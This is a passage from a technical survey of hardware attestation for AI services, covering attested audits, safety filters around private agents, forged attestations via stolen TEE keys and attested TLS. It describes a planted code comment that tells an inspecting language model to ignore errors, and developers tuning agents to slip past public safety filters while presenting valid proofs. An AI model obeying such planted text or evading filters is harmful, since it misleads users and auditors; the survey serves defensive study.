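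An outside log covers only what passes through it. When the researchers made the software show the model a false test result and write it in the log, their record of the model's messages also contained the false result. They caught it because they had also recorded whether each process on the machine succeeded or failed. Two other designs have the same limit. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system for checking claims about tests of AI agents, cannot account for a transaction that the platform withholds from its witness. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, numbers the messages on each monitored channel so that a missing one leaves a gap, but it cannot reveal missing messages on unmonitored channels.

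Dai and colleagues also assume that the system's operator is honest and that only its software may misbehave. The clinic cannot assume that the provider is honest, so someone other than the provider would have to control the outside log.

The clinic can check for itself that every answer to its own questions comes with a valid attestation report, since it sees every question it sends and every answer it receives. If its software rejects answers without one, the provider can't slip in an unattested answer. A regulator checking how the provider treated all its customers doesn't see all their questions and answers, so it can't do the same.

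### Matching the method to the fear

The table compares the two methods for all seven cases, with hardware and a ledger that work as designed.

| Case | Attestation of each answer | Anchoring of the log |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model replaces M | Exposes it, if the report covers the weights | Does not expose it |
| The provider alters x before M receives it | Exposes it, if the clinic kept x and the program hashes what it gives M | Helps only if the log contains the altered question and the clinic can prove what it sent |
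| The provider edits the log after the dispute begins | Exposes changes to x and y, if the clinic kept the report | Exposes a change to any part of the entry |
| The log was false when the provider wrote it | Exposes falsehoods about the model, x and y, but not about events outside the TEE | Does not expose it |
| The provider never logged the event | Does not expose it, unless the customer insists on a report for every answer | Does not expose it |
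| The provider reuses an old attestation | Exposes it through the nonce | Exposes it only if someone finds an earlier anchored copy |
| The original record is lost | Cannot recover it | Cannot recover it |

A clinic needs attestation if it suspects the provider of cheating when it answers a query. If the clinic only fears that the provider might tamper with its records once lawyers become involved, anchoring is enough and needs no special hardware. Anchoring can also protect the provider. If the provider can show that a log entry dates from before the dispute, the clinic will find it hard to argue that the entry was invented in response.

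### Showing only the favourable results

Both methods let users collect a lot of genuine evidence and show only the part that suits them. For example, a forecaster who wants to appear able to predict ten yes-or-no events can write down all 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations of outcomes. The forecaster salts and hashes each one, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree and anchors the root. After the events, the forecaster reveals the correct combination and the ten hashes that link it to the root.

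A cheat can timestamp every possible forecast and reveal only the correct one, which passes every check because it existed before the events and nobody has altered it. If each of ten events were a coin toss, an honest guesser would get them all right once in 1,024 attempts, whereas this method never fails. It also costs almost nothing, since Todd explains that OpenTimestamps can put 10,000 files under one root in a single Bitcoin transaction. A proof with ten hashes suggests a tree with up to 1,024 entries, but honest people who share a timestamping service with many others also get long proofs.

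A simpler version needs only one forecast. *A sealed prediction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gave a forecast only as a hash. Nearly eight years later, a reader noted that the writer had still not revealed the text. Another reader suspected that the writer had planned to reveal the forecast only if it came true.

One remedy is to allow each forecaster a single entry and keep unrevealed entries visible. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies this to AI systems that forecast real events. Each system submits one hash of its forecasts per round to a blockchain before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards. Anyone can see from the chain which systems submitted a hash but never revealed their forecasts.

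But anyone can register with a new blockchain address, so one person could enter 1,024 systems and advertise only the winner. This becomes harder over a long series of forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to detect a modest advantage over the market's predictions. Guaranteeing a perfect record over 350 events would take 2³⁵⁰ entries, although an impressive but imperfect record would take far fewer.

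A provider can select among attested runs in the same way, because M's answers vary from run to run. Suppose that M gives a flattering result on some test in 5% of runs. The provider runs M in a TEE 60 times. The probability of at least one flattering result is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95%. The provider submits the report for that run and discards the other 59. The report is genuine, and M did give that answer. Anchoring the hashes of all 60 reports would not help the reader unless the provider also had to disclose how many there were.

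AI companies have been able to select results in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Attestation could have confirmed which version earned each published score, but not how many other versions the company had tried.

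Imamura acknowledges the same problem with attested audits. A certificate shows that one audit produced one result, and the developer may have run many others. Imamura advises customers to specify which audits they require. This stops a developer from choosing among different tests, but not from repeating a randomized test until it passes.

A nonce alone does not prevent this, because the provider can run M many times with the same nonce and keep the best result. The measured program could derive M's random choices from the nonce, so that every run gives the same answer, provided the hardware computes identically each time. Alternatively, a counter that the provider cannot reset could number the runs, so that the 59 discarded runs would leave gaps in the numbering.

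## Attested test results and safety filters

An attested program can also test a model or filter its output. Suppose the clinic's provider advertises that M passed a safety test and that a filter checks every answer. Attestation supports the claim that the test and the filter ran, but not that they are good at catching dangerous answers or that the service is safe. To find out whether a test or filter is good, someone has to measure how often it is wrong. Even a good one can miss dangers it doesn't cover.

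### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A company that has trained a model usually won't give the weights to an outside tester. The tester doesn't want to hand over the questions either, because the company could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which both sides load their secrets into a TEE. An auditor agrees on the test with a regulator and supplies the code and questions, and the model provider supplies the weights. Users later want evidence that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested.

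1. **Preparation (optional).** The provider sends the encrypted model to a TEE, which makes a compressed copy and publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
2. **Audit.** A new TEE publishes an attestation report with a fresh public key. The provider and the auditor check the report and use the key to send in the model and the test. The program runs them in a sandbox, so that neither can interfere with the rest of the program. It releases a single overall result, R, and publishes an attestation in a transparency log.
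3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads the published attestations and accepts the provider's model only if its hash matches. It then answers the user's question and attests to the model, the question, the answer and R together.

If the clinic received a dangerous answer this way, it could take the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the test had missed something.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising documents) and ToxicChat (user messages, some written to provoke toxic replies).

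| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4-bit copy | 4-bit copy | 16-bit original |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of inference in the enclave at 2.2 times that on an ordinary CPU. By the prices in the table, it is about 48 times that on a GPU. Their summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of the 48-fold gap comes from running a language model on a CPU, which is necessary because Nitro Enclaves cannot use a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only a tenth, but it needed a larger machine at twice the hourly price.

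### The compressed copy, and what confidential GPUs change

The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the prototype tested a smaller copy. The attestation from the preparation step shows that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the full model would have got the same score. Schnabl and colleagues argue that a provider could deploy the full model and use this attestation to convince others that the test of the copy is a valid approximation.

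Their results support this only in part. The copy scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, though it also ran with different context settings. The toxicity rates were almost identical, but they are based on only 12 toxic replies from the copy and 13 from the original, so the copy's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The loss of accuracy could also mislead dangerously, because a copy that has lost some knowledge will look safer than the original on a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

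Confidential GPUs make the copy unnecessary for a model of this size, because it takes up about 15 gigabytes uncompressed and an H100 has at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that a version using such GPUs might cost as little as five times normal inference, and noted that protection did not yet extend across several GPUs. It now does, and their cost estimate looks far too high. Asad and Grunseid lost about 3% of throughput across eight protected GPUs. Wang and colleagues measured larger losses on an older chip, but still advise reserving only 15–25% extra capacity.

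In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an H100 to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so the enclave's attestation covered the answers but not the grades.

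In the design, each side approves the other's code before it runs. Either may black out parts of its code, and a program then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. The test of Gemini fell short of this because nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system image exactly, because the build uses private signing keys.

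Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, even though the purpose was to keep the questions from Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in the company, and they plan to revisit it. They also report that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

### Attested claims about data, training and accuracy

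Developers often publish a "model card", a short document that describes how they trained a model and how well it performs. Readers normally have to trust these claims. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with attested computations. A measured script inside an Intel SGX enclave loads the model and a dataset, hashes both, computes the property being reported and puts the result in an attestation report.

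For accuracy, the script computes

accuracy = (number of examples where M(x) equals the correct label) ÷ N

where N is the number of examples in the test dataset. One of its fairness measures is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a particular result:

|P(M(X) = 0 | group A) − P(M(X) = 0 | group B)|

Other attestations cover the make-up of the training data (such as the ratio of men to women), the training run, accuracy on inputs altered to fool the model, and individual answers. Attestations can be chained, so if one ties an answer to a model and another ties that model's hash to a test score, the clinic knows the score of the model that answered.

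Laminator's largest test model had fewer than 15 million parameters. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using Intel TDX and an H100. It also added attestation of fine-tuning, compression and whole chat sessions. Attesting the compression of an 8-billion-parameter model added 39 seconds to a job of about 13 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues rely on this link.

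Training data presents a further difficulty. It may be too large for protected memory, and training programs read it from disk in random order. Hashing the whole file beforehand would not help, because the host could change a record afterwards. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore turn each record, joined to its index number, into a large number and multiply these together modulo a prime:

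hash of dataset = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

The program can read the records in any order and get the same product, but if the host swaps two records, their index numbers no longer match and the product changes. The program must read every record exactly once.

The table shows how much time attestation added to each task. The figures for Chantasantitam and colleagues are recalculated from their running times, because the paper divides the added time by the total time including attestation, which makes large overheads look smaller.

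| Attested claim | Duddu and colleagues | Chantasantitam and colleagues, data in memory | Chantasantitam and colleagues, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data | 0.4–2% | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training run | up to 0.3% | 0.01% | 6% |
| Test score | up to 0.35% | 1–3% (MMLU) | 8–13% (MMLU) |
| One answer | 40–3,955% | 84–198% | – |
| Chat session of 50 questions | – | 4–13% | – |

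Attesting a single answer looks slow in both papers, but for different reasons. Laminator's smallest model answered in under a millisecond, while the hardware attestation took about 29 milliseconds. With a signing key made inside the enclave, Laminator's overhead for one answer fell to 17–117%. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, most of the added time came from hashing the whole model again for each answer, which took 15 to 27 seconds. Neither paper's overhead for single answers is a good guide to a service that runs a large model and hashes its weights once at start-up.

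Duddu and colleagues state that attestation guarantees which computation was done, not that it was done correctly. Their example is differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much a model reveals about any one person in its data. An attestation can confirm that a developer used such a method, but not that the implementation works. Likewise, a model may truly reach 95% accuracy on an easy dataset, but the clinic learns little from that result. Duddu and colleagues therefore want a trusted outside organisation to certify the datasets.

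Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. The proof shows that, if their assumptions about the hardware hold, an accepted output is the result of running the named operation on the named input. The proof treats the operation as a black box, so it would hold even if the operation were a worthless safety test.

### Judging code that nobody may read

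A customer can judge a public test by reading its code. Allen and colleagues point out that if the developer keeps the code secret, attestation alone cannot convince a customer that the code has any particular property. They favour having an attested auditor inspect the code and link its findings to the code's hash. A customer who later sees that hash in an attestation report knows which findings apply.

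*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a language model in a TEE to inspect the secret code. The customer asks questions such as whether the code implements a certain method, and the model may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits of information about the code. Rowstron tried this on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating it as private.

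The customer receives a language model's signed opinion, which may be mistaken. A developer could also plant a comment in the code that tells the model to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from a model that has to read the files. Instead, the system produces a signed record of everything the model read, so an investigator could find the comment later. But the developer holds that record and normally keeps it private, so it deters cheating only if a court or regulator can demand it.

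### A public filter around a private agent

Testing a model once does not control what it does afterwards, so Jin and colleagues run a filter on every response. The filter is part of a public wrapper program that passes messages, tool requests and answers between the user, the agent and its language model. The hardware measures the wrapper at launch. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private.

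The researchers tried three kinds of tampering, and the checks caught every change. Changing a line of the filter's code (10 trials) produced a wrong measurement, changing a random byte of the attestation document (100 trials) produced an invalid signature, and changing the response shown to the user (100 trials) produced a wrong hash.

They then used OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to compare an enclave on AWS with an ordinary server. Of the two filters, Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content and Loki checks factual claims against web searches.

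| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Making the attestation | – | 0.098 s | – |
| Checking it | – | 0.005 s | – |

The times varied widely between responses, so the percentages are rough. Loki's 16 seconds on an ordinary server would bother a chatbot user more than any delay the enclave adds.

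The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small server that can run the agent ($0.0104), mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, before any charges for the language models. A clinic's provider could easily afford it, though a hobbyist might not.

### How often the filter is wrong

Jin and colleagues also measured the filters' accuracy. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 41% of the messages it flagged were safe, and a recall of 0.54, meaning that it missed 46% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.56. Loki, which was tested on detecting false claims, had a higher F1 score of 0.76 but still missed about a fifth of them.

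A user could receive an unsafe answer with a valid attestation that the filter had checked it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

These error rates come from ordinary test data, and a developer who wants to deceive users can push them higher. Because users must be able to inspect the filter, the developer can inspect it too, and can privately adjust the agent until harmful answers get through. The paper's example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice while presenting valid proofs. None of the three tampering tests resembles this attack, because the developer changes neither the filter nor the answer.

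Jin and colleagues reply that users should insist on best-practice filters. They expect researchers to identify these through shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break them, since few users will evaluate a filter themselves. This would help against careless developers who choose a weak filter, but less against dishonest ones, who could practise getting past the recommended filter before deploying the agent.

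### Flawed code, late additions and outside models

A mistake in the measured program can also make an attestation prove less than it appears to. *Attestable Audits* states in its text that the audit's attestation binds the result R to the hashes of the model and the test, but in its program listing, the audit step gives the hardware only the two hashes. A program that followed the listing would leave R unsigned, so someone could publish a better score beside a genuine attestation. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a real program with the same mistake would still have a valid measurement.

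In Jin and colleagues' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent requests its own attestation, which they deliberately limited to the answer, leaving out the question. A user who asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency gets an attested "No". This would be dangerous for the clinic, because an attested "Yes, that dose is safe" could appear under a question about any dose.

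Parts that load after the measurement create another gap. Jin and colleagues would limit such parts to text that cannot execute, such as a prompt. This is not enough for OpenClaw, because the agent is designed to act on text and could follow a prompt to run a command that bypasses the filter. The wrapper also has to restrict which tools the agent can use. Trask and colleagues similarly warn that an administrator can still log in to an enclave and change the code after the hardware has signed its hash. They recommend disabling remote login altogether.

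The largest gap in the filter experiment was that the attestation did not cover Llama Guard 3, the language model that classified content as safe or unsafe. The model ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to model hosts. The attestation covered the code that requested each classification and acted on it. If the host had substituted a weaker model, every check would still have passed.

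Jin and colleagues reply that the public code shows exactly which outside services the program calls. The program can also confirm that it has reached the genuine service, and users can decide whether to trust that service. This is a fair answer for users who already trust OpenRouter and the hosts behind it. For others, the better solution is to run the filter's model on a confidential GPU and include its weights in the attestation. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, about the same as the largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues attested on a single H100. Rowstron's prototype also sends parts of the private code to an outside model, and he expects confidential GPUs to remove the need for this.

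## Attestations forged with stolen keys

Every check described so far depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip. If the clinic's provider obtains such a key, it can answer question x with a cheaper model than M on an ordinary server and write its own attestation report. It fills in M's published measurement, the hashes of x and y, the clinic's nonce and a current firmware version. It then signs the report with the stolen key and attaches the chip maker's genuine certificate. The report passes the clinic's checks because the certificates lead to the maker's root key, nobody has revoked them, the signature is valid, and the measurement and nonce match.

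If a verifier accepts any genuine chip with current firmware, a key stolen from any such chip can sign reports that it accepts, even if the chip was never in the server that the provider claims to use. A single theft therefore affects every customer with such a verifier. The thief can also get a key broker to release a secret model's weights, or collect questions that customers believe only a TEE can decrypt. Forging a report about a past answer is just as easy, and only a copy of the original report anchored before the theft would expose the forgery. The chip maker can revoke the chip's certificate once it learns which chip's key was stolen, but nobody has a reason to investigate if the forger is careful.

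### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and the rest of the machine. Intel credits WireTap to a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM to one from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues then extended WireTap to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory.

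| Attack | Servers affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which on SGX they could read and write at will |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

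According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap takes under 45 minutes. The researchers tried the attack on four blockchain networks. The test version of one, Secret Network, accepted a forged attestation and sent the researchers a secret meant for protected machines.

Battering RAM is a far cheaper attack. KU Leuven reports that it works despite Intel's and AMD's software fixes for BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024. The Hacker News (2025) notes that an attacker can use Battering RAM to corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

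TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, did the most damage to attestation. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already spied on a protected program by watching memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of the equipment for that attack at about $170,000 and built their own from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They took keys from Intel machines with every current update, which Intel's attestation rates at its highest level, so even a verifier that rejected outdated firmware would have accepted their forgeries. According to the Ritual developer, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and it still passed at that level.

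Chuang and colleagues also ran AI workloads without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU report was genuine, but it came from a different computer. Verifiers couldn't detect this because they rely on the CPU's measured software to link the two processors, and the CPU report was forged. One of the two applications they attacked was a front end for language models. It ran on dstack, software from Phala, the company whose gateway Venice uses.

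AMD's attestation key did not leak in this attack. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*, a paper on countermeasures, that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. On AMD chips, the Secure Processor signs attestations instead. But Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary software inside a virtual machine on AMD's newest generation of chips. Services that sign every answer with one key made inside the TEE are therefore exposed on AMD hardware too.

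### Why the memory encryption gives secrets away

All three attacks exploit the memory encryption in server processors, which is deterministic by design. Under the same key, identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone who watches the memory cannot decrypt it directly but can recognise a value that has appeared before, and for some programs that is enough to work out a secret.

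The older SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened the protection on servers so that it could cover a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that no microcode update can change the encryption, so existing machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

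Intel offers a partial defence on some recent Xeon processors. In an optional mode (Intel, 2025), the processor stores a short authentication code with each piece of memory and uses it to detect changes to the data. The codes take up space that would otherwise help correct memory errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. Intel recommends the mode against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with the memory. It would not stop an attacker who only observes the memory, as in TEE.fail, because the codes only detect changes.

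### Whether physical attacks count

Intel does not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It points out that it stated the limits of this memory encryption in 2021, and that the encryption offers little protection against someone with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

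Chip makers sometimes defend against attacks they don't promise to stop. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware updates from December 2025 against a different attack that also needs physical access. But firmware updates cannot replace the deterministic encryption, because it is part of the chip.

Asad and colleagues argue that the 2025 attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks outside the threat model. That is a fair account of what AMD promised, but it doesn't help customers who bought the technology to protect themselves from the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation fails if the party that runs the chip can take its keys.

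Chuang and colleagues found many services that use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. One is BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of BuilderNet's users without being detected.

### A software-only attack in 2026

The chip makers do promise to stop attackers who control only the server's software, and they can usually fix flaws that let such attackers in. In May 2026, for example, AMD (2026) released updates for a flaw that could have let a server's administrator run code on the Secure Processor. After such an update, verifiers can refuse reports from older firmware, because AMD's chips derive a different attestation key for each firmware version from a secret value called the root seed.

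In simplified form, the firmware with security version v, a number from 0 to 255, receives a value that the chip computes by hashing the seed repeatedly:

sᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(root seed)

The exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. Hashing sᵥ once more gives the previous version's value but not the next version's, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware can forge reports only for that version and earlier ones.

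Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the seed can compute the keys for every firmware version and forge a report for whichever version the verifier requires. Other researchers had extracted such secrets by disturbing a chip's power supply, which usually means opening the server, but Shen and Qin used only software. They assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the server's stored firmware, which is the kind of attacker SEV-SNP is meant to withstand.

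AMD could not dismiss this attack as physical. In a reply that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits a known flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that firmware from 2021 onwards blocks the earlier attack.

This answer helps an honest operator that keeps its servers up to date. But a dishonest provider can reinstall the old firmware on its own server, because Milan's first start-up code does not prevent this and cannot be changed. The provider can then extract the seed and sign reports that list the latest version. The published attack covers only Milan, so the clinic can guard against it by refusing reports from that generation, which a verifier can recognise from AMD's certificates.

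### Custody as a separate layer

The Ritual developer argues that discussions of TEEs tend to conflate isolation, measurement and custody, which are three separate layers of protection. Chip makers supply the first two. Custody concerns who physically controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. Before 2025, a customer could reasonably assume that a valid report came from an untampered machine, but the cheap forgeries mean that assumption is no longer reasonable.

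Cloud companies differ in how much evidence they provide that a machine is in their custody. Amazon signs Nitro attestations itself, so they show that the program ran on Amazon's machines. Microsoft certifies a key that shows a virtual machine is running in its Azure cloud, but the underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's operating system.

When the essay appeared, Google had no equivalent signature for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though it was reportedly working on one. Google published its firmware and signed the firmware's measurements, but the developer points out that anyone could run the same firmware on a TDX server in a basement and produce a report that looks like one from Google's data centre.

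### Four ways to show who holds the machine

Intel addresses the custody problem with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, or POE. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. A cloud company, a fleet manager or the owner signs the statement, not Intel. The verifier first checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the machine's identifier in Intel's evidence matches the one in the endorsement.

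An endorsement can remain valid after the facts it certifies have changed. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement early, so it recommends shorter periods. If a cloud company sold a server after one year, the endorsement could remain valid for another four unless someone reset the machine to factory settings, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. The scheme is also still new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of the tool, which extracts the identifiers.

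AMD offers cloud companies a signing key called the VLEK, and certifies each one for a single registered company. That company's chips can sign reports with the VLEK instead of their own keys, and the certificate shows which company's fleet a report came from. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving the VLEK for cloud companies, so a small provider with its own servers probably could not use it. The VLEK is also only as safe as the chip's own key, which protects it on its way to the chip. Someone who extracted the root seed from a Milan chip in a cloud company's fleet could probably obtain that company's VLEK too.

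Data-centre execution assurance, the scheme by Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module. The cloud company certifies the module's key, which shows that the TEE is running in the company's data centre. Sakurai objects that the module takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence and can have flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a flaw from 2026 that could let an attacker with high-level access to the machine falsify the module's attestation keys.

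Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, doesn't need the extra module and works with processors from different makers. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation report, then the organisation's certificate, and confirms that both refer to the same processor. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects an attack on it, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Despite its name, TEE Anchor does not involve anchoring on a ledger.

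In the prototype, these extra steps added 5.2 milliseconds to checking a TDX report and 5.5 milliseconds for SGX. Sakurai also tested AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, but had to emulate CCA because no production hardware was available.

TEE Anchor is meant to reject attestations forged with a stolen key. The chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from, and the organisation has not endorsed that processor. On AMD hardware, the verifier must compare the processor identifier in the report with the one in AMD's certificate for the key, because a forger can write any identifier in the report.

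### Trusting the endorser

Each of these methods shows which organisation has custody of the machine, but not how well that organisation guards it. If the clinic's provider endorses its own server, the clinic has only the provider's word that it will not attack the hardware. If the provider rents the server from a large cloud company, that company's endorsement is much more useful, because the provider cannot get to the machine. The clinic then has to trust the cloud company, which has no obvious interest in the dispute.

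Large data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, which make an attack by an outsider unlikely. An attack by an insider is harder to rule out, since the Ritual developer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Sakurai's threat model excludes both attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and tampering before delivery. Someone could extract a server's key and then sell the server to a cloud company, whose endorsement would cover the stolen key. On Intel machines, a factory reset before use can prevent this.

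An operator may not need an interposer. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, and its kernel runs code in those tables. Researchers have shown that a malicious host can use this code to read and change protected memory. Unless the measurement covers the tables, the attestation report still looks normal. According to the Ritual developer, Google's set-up did not let customers check the tables.

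Blockchain networks had hoped to let anyone with a valid attestation take part, but the developer found that every network that published a response to the attacks now restricts who can join, though some already did. Secret Network automatically admits machines hosted on Azure, but other machines need approval. Some networks support the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members inspect machines in person and vote on which to add. Customers therefore don't depend on a single company's signature, but registering each machine takes much more work.

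Removing the need for an endorser would require hardware that resists tampering by its owner. The developer describes research on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. That project alone is planned to last four years, and a complete processor built this way still needs a feasibility study.

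## Genuine attestations that vouch for the wrong connection

An attacker can sometimes succeed without forging a report. The clinic can verify a genuine report from an uncompromised machine running the right program and still send question x to a different machine, because the report shows that some TEE has loaded the program, but not that the clinic's connection ends inside that TEE.

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Each connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys:

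1. The clinic's computer, called the client, picks a secret number c and sends gᶜ together with a random number. The value g is public.
2. The server picks a secret number s and sends gˢ, its key share. Both sides can now compute gᶜˢ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᶜ and gˢ cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides confirm the handshake with "Finished" messages. From gᶜˢ and the record of the handshake they derive the keys that encrypt the actual data.

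The clinic can use the certificate to confirm that it has reached the provider, but not that the connection ends in a TEE. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that requests may pass through gateways and load balancers on the way. A suspect provider already holds the certificate's private key, so it can decrypt x on an ordinary server and then forward the question to the genuine TEE so that the service still behaves correctly.

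The harm depends on when the clinic checks reports. If every answer comes with its own report and the clinic checks each one, the machine in the middle can read x but cannot change y undetected. If the clinic checks a report only when it connects, that machine can also answer with a cheaper model.

### What attested TLS has to guarantee

Attested TLS combines the two checks by putting something from the connection in the report data. Many designs do this during the handshake, which is called intra-handshake or early attestation. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined such designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Their security goal can be written as:

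if the client accepts report r on a connection with key k, and the server produced r on a connection with key k′, then k = k′

They checked this for three keys. Level 1 uses the shared secret gᶜˢ, level 2 the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and level 3 the key that encrypts the client's data. A design that achieves a higher level also achieves the lower ones. The clinic needs level 3 because that key protects x.

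In a relay attack, another machine's genuine report is passed off as evidence about the attacker's end of the connection. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for one server ends at another. The researchers had already fixed the known diversion attacks in the model they started from, so any remaining failure would be a relay attack.

Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. One input, the early exporter, is a value both sides derive from the client's first message.

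| Contents of the report data | Where used | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing (original design) | None |
| Separate nonce for attestation | – | None |
| Early exporter | – | 1 |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | 1 |
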